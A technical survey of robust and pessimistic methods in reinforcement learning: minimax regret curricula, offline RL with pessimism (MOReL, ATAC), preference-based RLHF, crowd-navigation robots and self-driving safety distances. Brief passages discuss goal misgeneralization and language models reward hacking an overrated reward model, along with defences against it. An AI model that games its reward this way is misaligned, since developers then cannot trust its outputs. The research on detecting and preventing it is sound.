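The experimenters designed all of these tasks to contain irreducible regret. *Refining Minimax Regret* acknowledges that stalled learning has not been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level. ReMiDi also has to work out whether the agent could have had the same experience on an earlier level. This is easy in a deterministic simulator, but if events were random, the program would have to learn to estimate it.

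### What the programs measure instead of regret

The ReMiDi experiments used exact regret where the experimenters could compute it, but most training programs rely on estimates. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common estimates. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts the return it now expects. Positive value loss averages the agent's prediction errors over the steps that turned out better than predicted.

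Rutherford and colleagues tested the two regret estimates, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, on a simulated robot that finds its way with a laser range sensor. They collected 2,500 levels, 250 from each tenth of the range of success rates, and compared each estimate with how often the robot succeeded. A useful score would be highest for levels that the robot solves sometimes but not always. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with whether levels were of this kind, and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly, but was so noisy that it was also high for levels the robot had already mastered. Much of the training therefore taught the robot nothing. Both estimates depend on the robot's predictions of its own returns, which Rutherford and colleagues suspect are poor because the robot sees little of its surroundings.

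Estimating regret weakens the method's guarantee. In theory, training that reaches equilibrium minimizes the maximum true regret, but a program that uses estimates can reach a point where only the estimated regret is small. For example, if an agent has never solved a maze and expects to fail, Maximum Monte Carlo estimates its regret as 0 − 0 = 0. The maze may be solvable, with a true regret of 0.9, but it gets the same estimate as a maze whose goal is walled in. PAIRED made the same error in So and colleagues' comparison with Feasibility-Guided Exploration.

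Rutherford and colleagues also tried scoring levels by the robot's failure rate, 1 − p, where p is its success rate. This score is close to true regret on solvable levels, and the method trained robust robots when the generator could sample only those. When the generator could sample any level, the method performed poorly because the generator favoured unsolvable levels, where the robot always fails and the score is 1 even though the regret is 0. Without a separate test of which levels are solvable, the generator becomes a minimax adversary again.

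Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), gives each level a score of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so levels that the agent solves half the time score highest. By default, SFL tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and draws half of its training levels from them. To measure robustness, the researchers ran each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the ones where it did worst. In the single-robot task, SFL did better than the established methods on these worst levels, though all the methods had similar averages over the full set. SFL also did better in three other tasks, including one with several robots.

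SFL avoids unsolvable levels without having to identify them, but it gives up the regret guarantee and does not solve the T-maze problem. An agent that chooses a direction at random there succeeds half the time, which gives the T-maze the highest possible score of 0.25. A level that the agent is learning to solve can get the same score as one where it succeeds only by luck. Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, but this does not exclude a T-maze with a hidden goal.

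### Learning the wrong goal

Minimax regret may also help with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. In one task that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner then behaves almost the same as one that has learned to go to the cheese, but after training the cheese may be anywhere.

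Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000. Ignoring the cheese in that maze lowers the average return by at most 0.001, so a training program that gets within 0.01 of the best average may produce a mouse with the wrong goal. But that mouse's regret in the unusual mazes can be close to 1, so a generator designed to produce mazes with large regret will build more of them.

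Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. An agent whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. On any later mixture of levels, its average return is within ε of the best achievable, however rare those levels were in training.

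Irreducible regret weakens this guarantee. When the agent cannot see the whole level, the bound becomes ε + g, where g is the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the regret that is unavoidable in the levels the agent will meet. With T-mazes in training and only ordinary mazes afterwards, g is 1 − 0 = 1. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so an agent that never solves one has regret of at most 0.9 and still satisfies the bound. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest fixing this with a refinement like the one behind ReMiDi.

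The experiments used three tasks and varied the share of training levels in which the intended and mistaken goals led to different behaviour. In the corner task, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes needed the cheese to be outside the corner in about 10 percent of them to learn the right goal. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent. The most capable method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it has stored. When it could use exact regret, it was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

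On a task where a mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on random levels. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so the mouse learned to collect every key, but this wasted time in the test levels, which had ten keys and three chests. ACCEL estimated the best possible return on a level as the highest return the mouse had achieved there. With so few chests, a mouse that collected every key seldom achieved a high return by chance, so ACCEL underestimated its regret on the levels that would have corrected the habit.

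A generator also has to be able to produce levels that separate the two goals. When the cheese was always in the corner and ACCEL could change only the walls and the mouse's starting position, it never built such a level. When it could move the cheese anywhere, it found these levels and trained the mouse on them. This works only if the reward is correct in those unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is. If the developer's reward is wrong there, a policy that does what the developer intended will have a large regret, so the generator will select those levels and training on them will steer the agent away from the intended behavior.

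## Learning from a fixed dataset that is silent about some actions

The maze and robot experiments relied on simulators, which can supply new levels for as long as training lasts. A hospital that wants software to recommend drug doses has no reliable simulator of its patients and cannot let the software experiment on them, but it has years of records. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on such a fixed log. Each entry contains a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the state that followed. Researchers call the rule that produced the logged actions the behaviour policy, which in the hospital is the way the doctors chose doses.

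Few logs contain every action in every state, and the agent cannot fill the gaps by trying things out. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online learning, where the standard strategy is optimism, which raises the estimates for little-tried actions so that the agent tries them and collects data. Offline, the agent never collects the data that would correct an inflated estimate. The usual strategy is therefore pessimism, which values each option by a low but plausible estimate of its return.

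Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the pessimistic objective as

max over policies π of min over plausible models M of J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is the return of π in model M, and a model is plausible if it fits the log well enough. This is maximin with an uncertainty set built from data, so it can end in a tie like any other maximin rule.

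### Why learning without pessimism goes wrong

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. One action gives 1 99 percent of the time, and the log contains 10,000 tries of it. The other 999 give 1 only 1 percent of the time, and the log contains a single try of each. A naive learner picks the action with the highest average reward in the log. The good action will almost certainly have failed at least once, so its average is just under 1. But about ten of the bad actions will have succeeded on their only try, so their averages are exactly 1. The naive learner therefore almost always picks a bad action, and adding a million more tries of the good action to the log would not change this.

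Buckman and colleagues trace the failure to an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy, Ĵ(π) the learner's estimate and π* the best policy. If the learner picks the policy with the highest estimate, its regret is at most

[J(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + max over π′ of [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)]

for any choice of π in the first bracket. That bracket is small as long as the learner does not underestimate every good policy. The second is small only if the learner overestimates no policy by much, which is far harder to achieve. With two actions in each of 50 states there are about 10^15 deterministic policies, and a log can be informative about only a few of them.

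A pessimistic learner replaces each estimate with a lower bound on the return, so the second term disappears. In the example, a bound that holds for all 1,000 actions at once with 95 percent confidence is about 0.97 for the good action and almost 0 for an action tried once, so the learner picks the good action.

The learner needs a log that covers one good policy well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a common measure of coverage, the largest ratio between how often a policy takes an action in a state and how often that state-action pair appears in the log. If a policy takes some action 90 times as often as the behaviour policy did, the standard guarantee requires about 90 times as much data as it would for the behaviour policy. If the action never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee fails.

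Buckman and colleagues multiply the penalty for uncertainty by a number α between 0 and 1. Raising α reduces the harm from overestimates but also makes the learner underrate good policies, and the best value generally lies between the extremes. Subtracting the same large constant from every estimate produces valid lower bounds but doesn't help the learner choose, because the ranking of the policies stays the same. Buckman and colleagues call this blind pessimism. The R-contamination adversary had a similar defect, since it could send the agent to the worst state with the same probability whatever action the agent took.

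A simpler form of pessimism penalizes a policy for differing from the behaviour policy, even when the log contains enough data to justify the difference. In Buckman and colleagues' version, any α of at least 1 − γ makes the agent imitate the log, so an α of 0.01 is enough when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

### A penalty state for the unknown

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) applies pessimism by adding a state to the agent's model of the world. The program learns a model from the log, then divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's predictions for it are guaranteed to be nearly right. Such guarantees are seldom available in practice, so the practical version trains four neural networks on the same log and treats a pair as unknown when their predictions differ too much. In the altered model, taking an unknown action sends the agent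 to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. The program then plans in this model as usual.

HALT resembles the worst state under R-contamination, but the agent can avoid HALT by keeping to known actions. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in the learned model, no policy's return in the altered model exceeds its real return. If a policy first takes an unknown action after T steps, the largest possible shortfall is proportional to γ^T. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, γ^T is 0.82 when T is 20 and 0.007 when T is 500. Unlike blind pessimism, the penalty therefore distinguishes between these policies.

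In tests on four simulated robots with five logs each, MOReL had the best score in 12 of the 20 cases, against 5 for the best earlier method. Planning in the learned model without HALT worked fairly well at first, but performance often collapsed after a few hundred updates as the planner began to exploit the model's errors. Scores also depended heavily on the quality of the log. A four-legged robot scored 3,663 with a log from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with one from random actions. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable for any offline method if the best policy reaches situations the log does not cover.

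The construction fails if every action in the starting state is unknown, because every policy then reaches HALT after one step and raising κ lowers all their returns equally. Under Kidambi and colleagues' formal definition, the agent still collects the reward for its first action, so it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Heger's Q-learning agent did the same in a world where every action might lead to the worst state.

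MOReL's construction is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode with no further reward when the agent enters an unreliable region, instead of imposing a large penalty. This discourages the agent only if it could expect a positive return by continuing. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, stopping with a further return of 0 would be better than continuing, so the agent would have a reason to seek out unreliable regions.

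### When every lower bound is at the floor

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, A and B, each of which either succeeds or fails. In the log, A succeeds two thirds of the time and B one third. A standard 95 percent lower bound on a success rate is the observed rate minus √(1.5/n), where n is the number of tries, or 0 if the result is negative. The table shows the bounds for logs of three sizes.

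| Tries of each action | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

With three tries of each action, both bounds are at the floor, so the agent has no reason to prefer A. Negative success rates are impossible, and keeping them to break the tie is unsafe. If the log contains 3 tries of A and 12 of B, the formula gives −0.04 for A and −0.02 for B, so the agent would choose B even though it succeeded half as often.

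Calculating the lower bounds exactly from the binomial distribution removes this tie, giving 0.135 for A and 0.017 for B after three tries each. The formula in the table gives looser bounds because it holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. Zanette and colleagues note more generally that overestimating uncertainty produces policies that are too conservative.

No statistical method helps if the uncertainty is about something both actions share. Suppose A and B are two roads to the same bridge, and no logged journey reached it. We can't tell from the log whether the bridge is closed, which would be an uncontrollable catastrophic state, so the lowest plausible success rate is 0 for both roads, however many times drivers have tried each.

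By Buckman and colleagues' inequality, the regret of a learner that uses lower bounds is at most J(π*) minus the highest lower bound. If all the lower bounds are 0, this guarantees only that the regret is at most J(π*), which is true of any policy whose return cannot be negative.

One alternative is to average over the plausible models instead of taking the worst. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two slot-machine arms. In the logged data, one arm pays half the time and the other is never pulled. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a pessimistic agent pulls the familiar arm all 100 times, even if the other would pay every time. The paper's agent trains on a range of guesses about the unseen arm and remembers its results, so it tries that arm briefly and then keeps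 to the better one. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unseen arm is bad and much better when that arm is good.

The full method, NEUBAY, performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods across 33 benchmark datasets and set new records on seven of them. Its advantage was greatest where the logged behaviour was poor. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also argues for averaging, citing evidence that pessimism may make agents generalize less well. But an agent of this kind experiments after deployment. That is acceptable with slot machines, but a hospital may have chosen offline learning to avoid such experiments.

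### Measuring the gain over the behaviour policy

A pessimist who does not want to experiment can compare each policy with the behaviour policy, μ. Researchers call the objective given by Zanette and colleagues absolute pessimism, because it considers the worst return. Relative pessimism considers the worst gain:

max over π of min over M of [J_M(π) − J_M(μ)].

Under a baseline-relative criterion, the behaviour policy always scores 0, so any highest-scoring policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy in every plausible model.

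*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example of the advantage of relative pessimism. A company is considering a new policy that earns 1 more than its current one at the first step. An uncertain step follows, which adds either 10 or the same −10 to the return of both policies. A common safety test rejects the new policy because its worst return, −9, is below the current policy's best return, 10. But those two returns can't occur together, since they require different outcomes of the uncertain step. Relative pessimism compares the policies under the same outcome, and accepts the new one because it earns 1 more either way.

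Guaranteeing a gain may require choosing at random. In another of the paper's examples, one change gains 1 under the first plausible model and nothing under the second, while another does the reverse. Neither guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss gains 1/2 on average under both models.

The criterion is harder to compute than absolute pessimism. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, a property that makes ordinary robust planning tractable. Their approximation assumes that the company knows exactly what happens when it follows its current policy, which is reasonable if that policy produced the data. In a simulation of customers using a website, the approximation gave much larger improvements than standard methods when data were scarce, because it kept the current policy wherever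 the model was unreliable.

### The game in ATAC

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought relative pessimism to neural networks. Their method, ATAC, is a game between two programs. The actor proposes a policy π. The critic assigns a score f(s, a) to every action a in every state s, as an estimate of the return from taking that action and following π afterwards. The critic's estimate of the actor's advantage is

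L(π, f) = average over the log of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)],

where f(s, π) is the average score of the actions π would take in state s, and a is the action in the log. The actor tries to make L large. The critic chooses f to minimize

L(π, f) + β × E(π, f),

where E measures how badly the scores violate the Bellman equation on the logged data. The number β, which is at least 0, sets the price the critic pays for contradicting the log. A smaller β makes the method more pessimistic.

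If the actor copies the behaviour policy, f(s, π) and f(s, a) have the same average, so L is exactly 0 for any scores the critic assigns and any value of β.

For any other policy π, L is at most the true gain multiplied by 1 − γ, or (1 − γ)[J(π) − J(μ)]. If the critic used the true scores for π, which satisfy the Bellman equation, E would be 0 and L would equal this bound. The scores the critic chooses make L + βE no higher than the bound, and since E is never negative, L is no higher either. The actor can get an L of 0 by copying the behaviour policy, so the policy it chooses has an L of at least 0 and therefore a true gain of at least 0.

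The proof assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent the true scores, and an actor that can represent the behaviour policy. With limited data, the guarantee holds to within a statistical error that grows with β.

Setting β to 0 lets the critic ignore the logged rewards, which shows how the two kinds of pessimism differ. Under absolute pessimism, the critic can give every action a score of 0, so every policy has the same worst case. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting solutions degenerate. Under relative pessimism, a critic with enough freedom can give a negative L to any policy that departs from the logged behaviour, so the actor learns to imitate the log, which is a modest but usable policy.

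Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. They also built an absolute version of ATAC that differs only in what the critic minimizes. The table shows median scores over ten training runs for six of the 24 logs.

| Log | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Absolute version |
|---|---|---|---|
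| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

On the two medium-expert logs in the table, the absolute version did worse than the behaviour policy that produced the data, while ATAC did much better. On a hopper log, ATAC improved on the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, but the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. The wider range matters because β is difficult to choose offline. Cheng and colleagues chose it for each log by testing the trained robots in the simulator, and a hospital could not run such tests on its patients.

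ATAC scored only 3.9 on the random HalfCheetah log, where other methods scored above 35. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a learning rate that was wrong for the task. The data in the last row came from a person controlling a simulated hand holding a pen, and no method came close to the person's score. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor could not represent the person's behaviour, which would violate one of the assumptions behind the guarantee.

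### The meteor table with a baseline

Relative pessimism does less well on the meteor table. In version 1, the meteor reduces every payoff to 0. With Wait as the baseline, Work gains 6 on an ordinary day and Gamble loses 2, while both gain 0 under the meteor. The worst-case gains are 0 for Work, 0 for Wait and −2 for Gamble. The criterion rules out Gamble, which maximin did not, but it ranks Work and Wait equally.

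The same thing happens whenever every policy gets the same payoff in some state. Each policy gains 0 over the baseline there, so no policy's worst-case gain can be above 0. The baseline's own worst-case gain is 0 by definition, so other policies can at most tie with it.

The result also depends on which action is the baseline. The table shows the worst-case gains in version 1 for each possible choice.

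| Baseline | Work | Wait | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | −6 | −8 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Gamble | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a good baseline, the criterion selects the right action. With the worst one, it returns to the complete tie that maximin produced.

As with maximin, rejecting dominated options would break these ties in favour of Work but would not help with near-ties. In version 2, Work scores 0.1 less than Wait if the meteor hits, so the agent waits when Wait is the baseline. In version 3, maximin selects Gamble, but this criterion rejects Gamble because it loses 2 on an ordinary day.

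The result was better in Petrik and colleagues' example because the uncertain step left the first step's gain of 1 intact, whereas the meteor wipes out the gain itself. When an agent learns from a log, which case applies depends on whether the data rule out the models in which nothing the agent does makes a difference. ATAC penalizes its critic for such a model if the logged rewards contradict it. If every route leads over the unexplored bridge, the logged rewards do not contradict it, and every route's worst-case gain over the usual route is at most 0.

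### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimistic agents sometimes succeed for reasons that have little to do with their rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. Agents trained on some of these datasets still learned to hop and walk well, in a few cases better than agents trained on the true rewards.

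With all rewards at zero, every policy that stays within the logged data has the same return, so only the pessimistic penalty for leaving the data guides the agent. In most of the hopper logs, recording stopped when the robot fell, so an agent can stay within the data for long only by staying upright. Because people collected the data this way, the penalty favours good behaviour. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

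They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms, including ATAC. The effect was strong for logs in which longer episodes had higher returns, and for logs of expert behaviour. It was weaker for logs that mixed many different policies, because an agent could stay within the data in many ways, not all of them good. In the HalfCheetah logs, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the robot does. Agents trained on these logs with the wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or a simple imitator.

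Designers can use this tendency deliberately. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from a set of logs and trained ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods, and in most tasks they rarely behaved unsafely. But if the people who produced a log avoided the right action, a pessimistic agent will avoid it too, even when it is trained with the correct reward.

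The experiments also make the benchmark results for ATAC and MOReL harder to interpret, since a high score on a hopper log may come partly from how the log was cut. Li and colleagues recommend training each method on wrong rewards as a control.

### Learning from comparisons between answers

Developers of language models often have no numerical rewards. Instead, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 0 depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(1) − r(0). Adding 100 to every reward would not change these probabilities, so the data can determine the rewards only up to a constant.

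Absolute pessimism is arbitrary here because comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards. Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons. The first gives 5 to answer A and 0 to answer B. The second rates B higher than A by 1, and adding the same constant to both of its rewards would not change the comparisons it predicts. If it gives 10 to A and 11 to B, the worst cases are 5 for A and 0 for B, so the agent chooses A. If it gives −10 to A and −9 to B, those are the worst cases, so the agent chooses B.

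Zhan and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the expected reward of a reference policy. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, collects all the reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over the reference across these functions. If the reference always gives answer B, the advantage of A is 5 under the first function and −1 under the second, whatever the constant, so the agent chooses B. If the reference always gives A, the agent chooses A. The choice therefore depends on the reference, as it did in the meteor table.

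FREEHAND's formula looks like the one in ATAC, but Zhan and colleagues call the similarity superficial. Cheng and colleagues subtract a baseline in ATAC to guarantee an improvement, whereas FREEHAND subtracts one because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhan and colleagues recommend a reference policy that produces answers like those in the data. They prove that FREEHAND can match any policy the data cover well, though its planning step is computationally hard in general. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee for a pessimistic actor–critic method that learns from comparisons. Adapting the method from numerical scores for whole episodes to comparisons requires changing only the step that fits the rewards.

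Research on language models has used pessimism mainly against reward hacking, in which the language model exploits answers that the reward model overrates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low rewards to a policy trained to get high ones. It also warns that too much pessimism rules out good policies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proves that, for a simple linear reward model, the paper's penalty on unusual answers is equivalent to optimizing the worst reward in a confidence set.

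Most such training already includes a reference policy in another form. Developers subtract a penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the model's answers become less like those of the original model. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(η r(y)),

where π_ref is the original model and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all these terms by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^η times as likely as it was under the original model. The penalty therefore limits how far the model can move towards an answer that the reward model overrates.

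*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with this penalty, a learner can use the estimated rewards without adjustment and still learn efficiently. In its experiments, this approach performed about as well as more complex methods. The guarantee is much weaker when the penalty is small. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the error bound for a learner without added pessimism contains a factor of e^η, which grows from about 2.7 when η is 1 to about 22,000 when η is 10. The bound for a pessimistic learner replaces that factor with a measure of how well the data cover the best policy, so pessimism is most useful when the penalty is weak and the coverage is good.

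## Robots in crowds and cars in traffic

Planners for robots that move among people have often assumed that people will not respond to the robot. In a dense crowd, every way forward then seems to lead to a collision, so the robot stops. A robust planner may make the opposite mistake by treating the wind as an opponent that reacts.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes a needless detour, even though a usable path typically exists.

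Part of the cause is that uncertainty grows with time. A simple planner predicts each pedestrian separately, usually by assuming the person will keep the same velocity. If it knows each velocity to within half a metre per second, a walker could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1 metre after two seconds, and 5 metres after ten. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second needs 20 seconds to cross a six-metre room, so a few circles cover the room before the robot is halfway across.

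A strict planner forbids any path that enters one of the circles. Under this worst-case reasoning, all forward paths tie exactly, because the worst case on each is a collision. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) similarly describes freezing as the result of combining overly conservative predictions until they block every movement.

Planners that do not use the worst case can freeze too. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) analyses a planner that minimizes the expected cost of a path, which is its length plus penalties for collisions, averaged over the predicted movements of the crowd. He proves that this planner can freeze even with perfect predictions. If the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, the average and the worst case are the same, but enough people in a fixed area still leave no free path. A common example is a group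 walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. They would move apart to let someone through, but the planner assumes the row will stay closed and steers around it.

Trautman proves that removing uncertainty about individuals is not enough to prevent freezing in a dense crowd, and concludes that this uncertainty has little to do with freezing. He acknowledges, though, that better predictions help in a sparser crowd. The assumption that people ignore the robot causes problems with or without uncertainty, and under any criterion. It makes a collision look like a catastrophe that no action can prevent, when the robot could have avoided it by moving forward and letting people step aside.

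### Planning for people who make room

Trautman's repair therefore changes the model of the crowd and leaves the criterion for choosing a path mostly aside. The program first learns a probability distribution over paths for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies these distributions together, along with a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much space they keep and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers occupy the same spot, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.99 at three times that distance. A forecast in which two people collide becomes very improbable, while one in which both swerve slightly remains plausible. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, including its own, takes the first step and recalculates.

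A simpler fix would be to assume that everyone gives way to the robot. Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. In the joint model, the robot also gives way. If someone keeps walking towards it, the observations eventually outweigh the expectation that the person will move aside, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). A robot had to travel six metres through the people who happened to be there. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was moving to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

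| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs (%) | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63 | 63 |
| Cooperative, one known goal per person | 89 | 28 | 42 |
| Cooperative, several possible goals | 108 | 19 | 32 |

The cooperative planners faced thinner crowds on average, so the failure rates need adjusting. The last column shows each planner's failure rate reweighted by crowd density to match the mix of crowds that the first planner faced. This reduces the best cooperative planner's advantage from about threefold to twofold. That planner's failure rates in the densest crowds come from only a few runs. The operator also walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved.

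The planner that predicted each person's movement separately often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. A simpler planner drove straight ahead and discarded any speed at which a collision in the next half second was too likely. It was always safe, but it stopped when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, the cooperative planners failed consistently too.

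### A car that cannot rule out being hit

Drivers also rely on others to make room. A car that changed lanes only into gaps so large that nobody had to adjust would block traffic, according to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a situation in which a car cannot count on other drivers to cooperate. The car is in the middle lane of a highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. Any of them could swerve into it, and it can do nothing to prevent this, so every action has the same worst case, as in the meteor table. To guarantee that the car would never be in a collision, a designer would have to keep it out of such situations. These arise on every highway with more than two lanes, so the researchers say that this "amounts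 to staying in the parking lot".

Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), makes a weaker promise, which is that the car will never cause a crash. It turns the legal duty of reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five rules:

1. Never run into a vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when changing lanes.
3. Do not take the right of way if others have not given it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
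5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS is a conditional criterion, because it requires the car to guard only against behaviour within stated limits. The condition here concerns what other drivers do, whereas in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning* it was that some policy could do the task. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and permission to drive assertively.

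### The safe following distance

The first rule shows how the guarantee works. Suppose a car moving at speed v_r follows another moving at speed v_f. The front car may brake suddenly, but no harder than b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a throughout that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder.

The front car travels at least v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The rear car travels at most v_r ρ + ½aρ² while responding, by which time its speed is v_r + aρ, and at most (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) while braking. The safe distance is the difference between the two totals:

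d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. If the two cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, and that ρ is 0.5 seconds and a is 2 m/s². Two existing rules suggest values for the braking limits. IEEE (2022), an engineering association that publishes technical standards, cites a German regulation that lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². It also cites a UN rule for automated lane-keeping systems, which treats braking by the car itself at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. With b_max = 10 and b_min = 5, the safe distance is

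8.3 + 0.3 + 31.2 − 13.9 = 25.9 metres.

The 2021 text of the UN rule, as reproduced by Lexploria, sets a minimum of 26.7 metres at this speed.

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after its response time, until it stops or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car stays within its limit and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a computer-checked proof.

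### What the braking limits decide

The table repeats the calculation for different values of b_max. The last column gives the number of cars one lane could carry per hour if each car were five metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead (m/s²) | Safe distance (metres) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | 3,530 |
| 7 | 20.0 | 2,400 |
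| 10 | 25.9 | 1,940 |
| No limit | 39.8 | 1,340 |

With no assumed limit on how hard cars can brake, the follower must treat every car ahead as already stopped. The guarantee then holds however hard they brake, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally.

A low limit keeps traffic moving but weakens the guarantee. Suppose a follower assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 5 and keeps 12 metres back, but the car ahead brakes at 10. If the follower responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the model allows, it hits the stopped car at about 42 kilometres per hour. The follower has obeyed its rule, but the proof doesn't apply because the car ahead braked harder than the assumed limit.

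Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, with different values for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. Setting these limits is similar to choosing the threshold λ for training robots. In both cases, the mathematical guarantee of performance applies within a boundary that people have to choose.

### A standard without numbers

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, applies the same idea to automated driving in general. For a set of common situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a car's safety model must include. When the car is following another vehicle, for example, the model must include an assumed limit on how hard that vehicle will brake. The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate.

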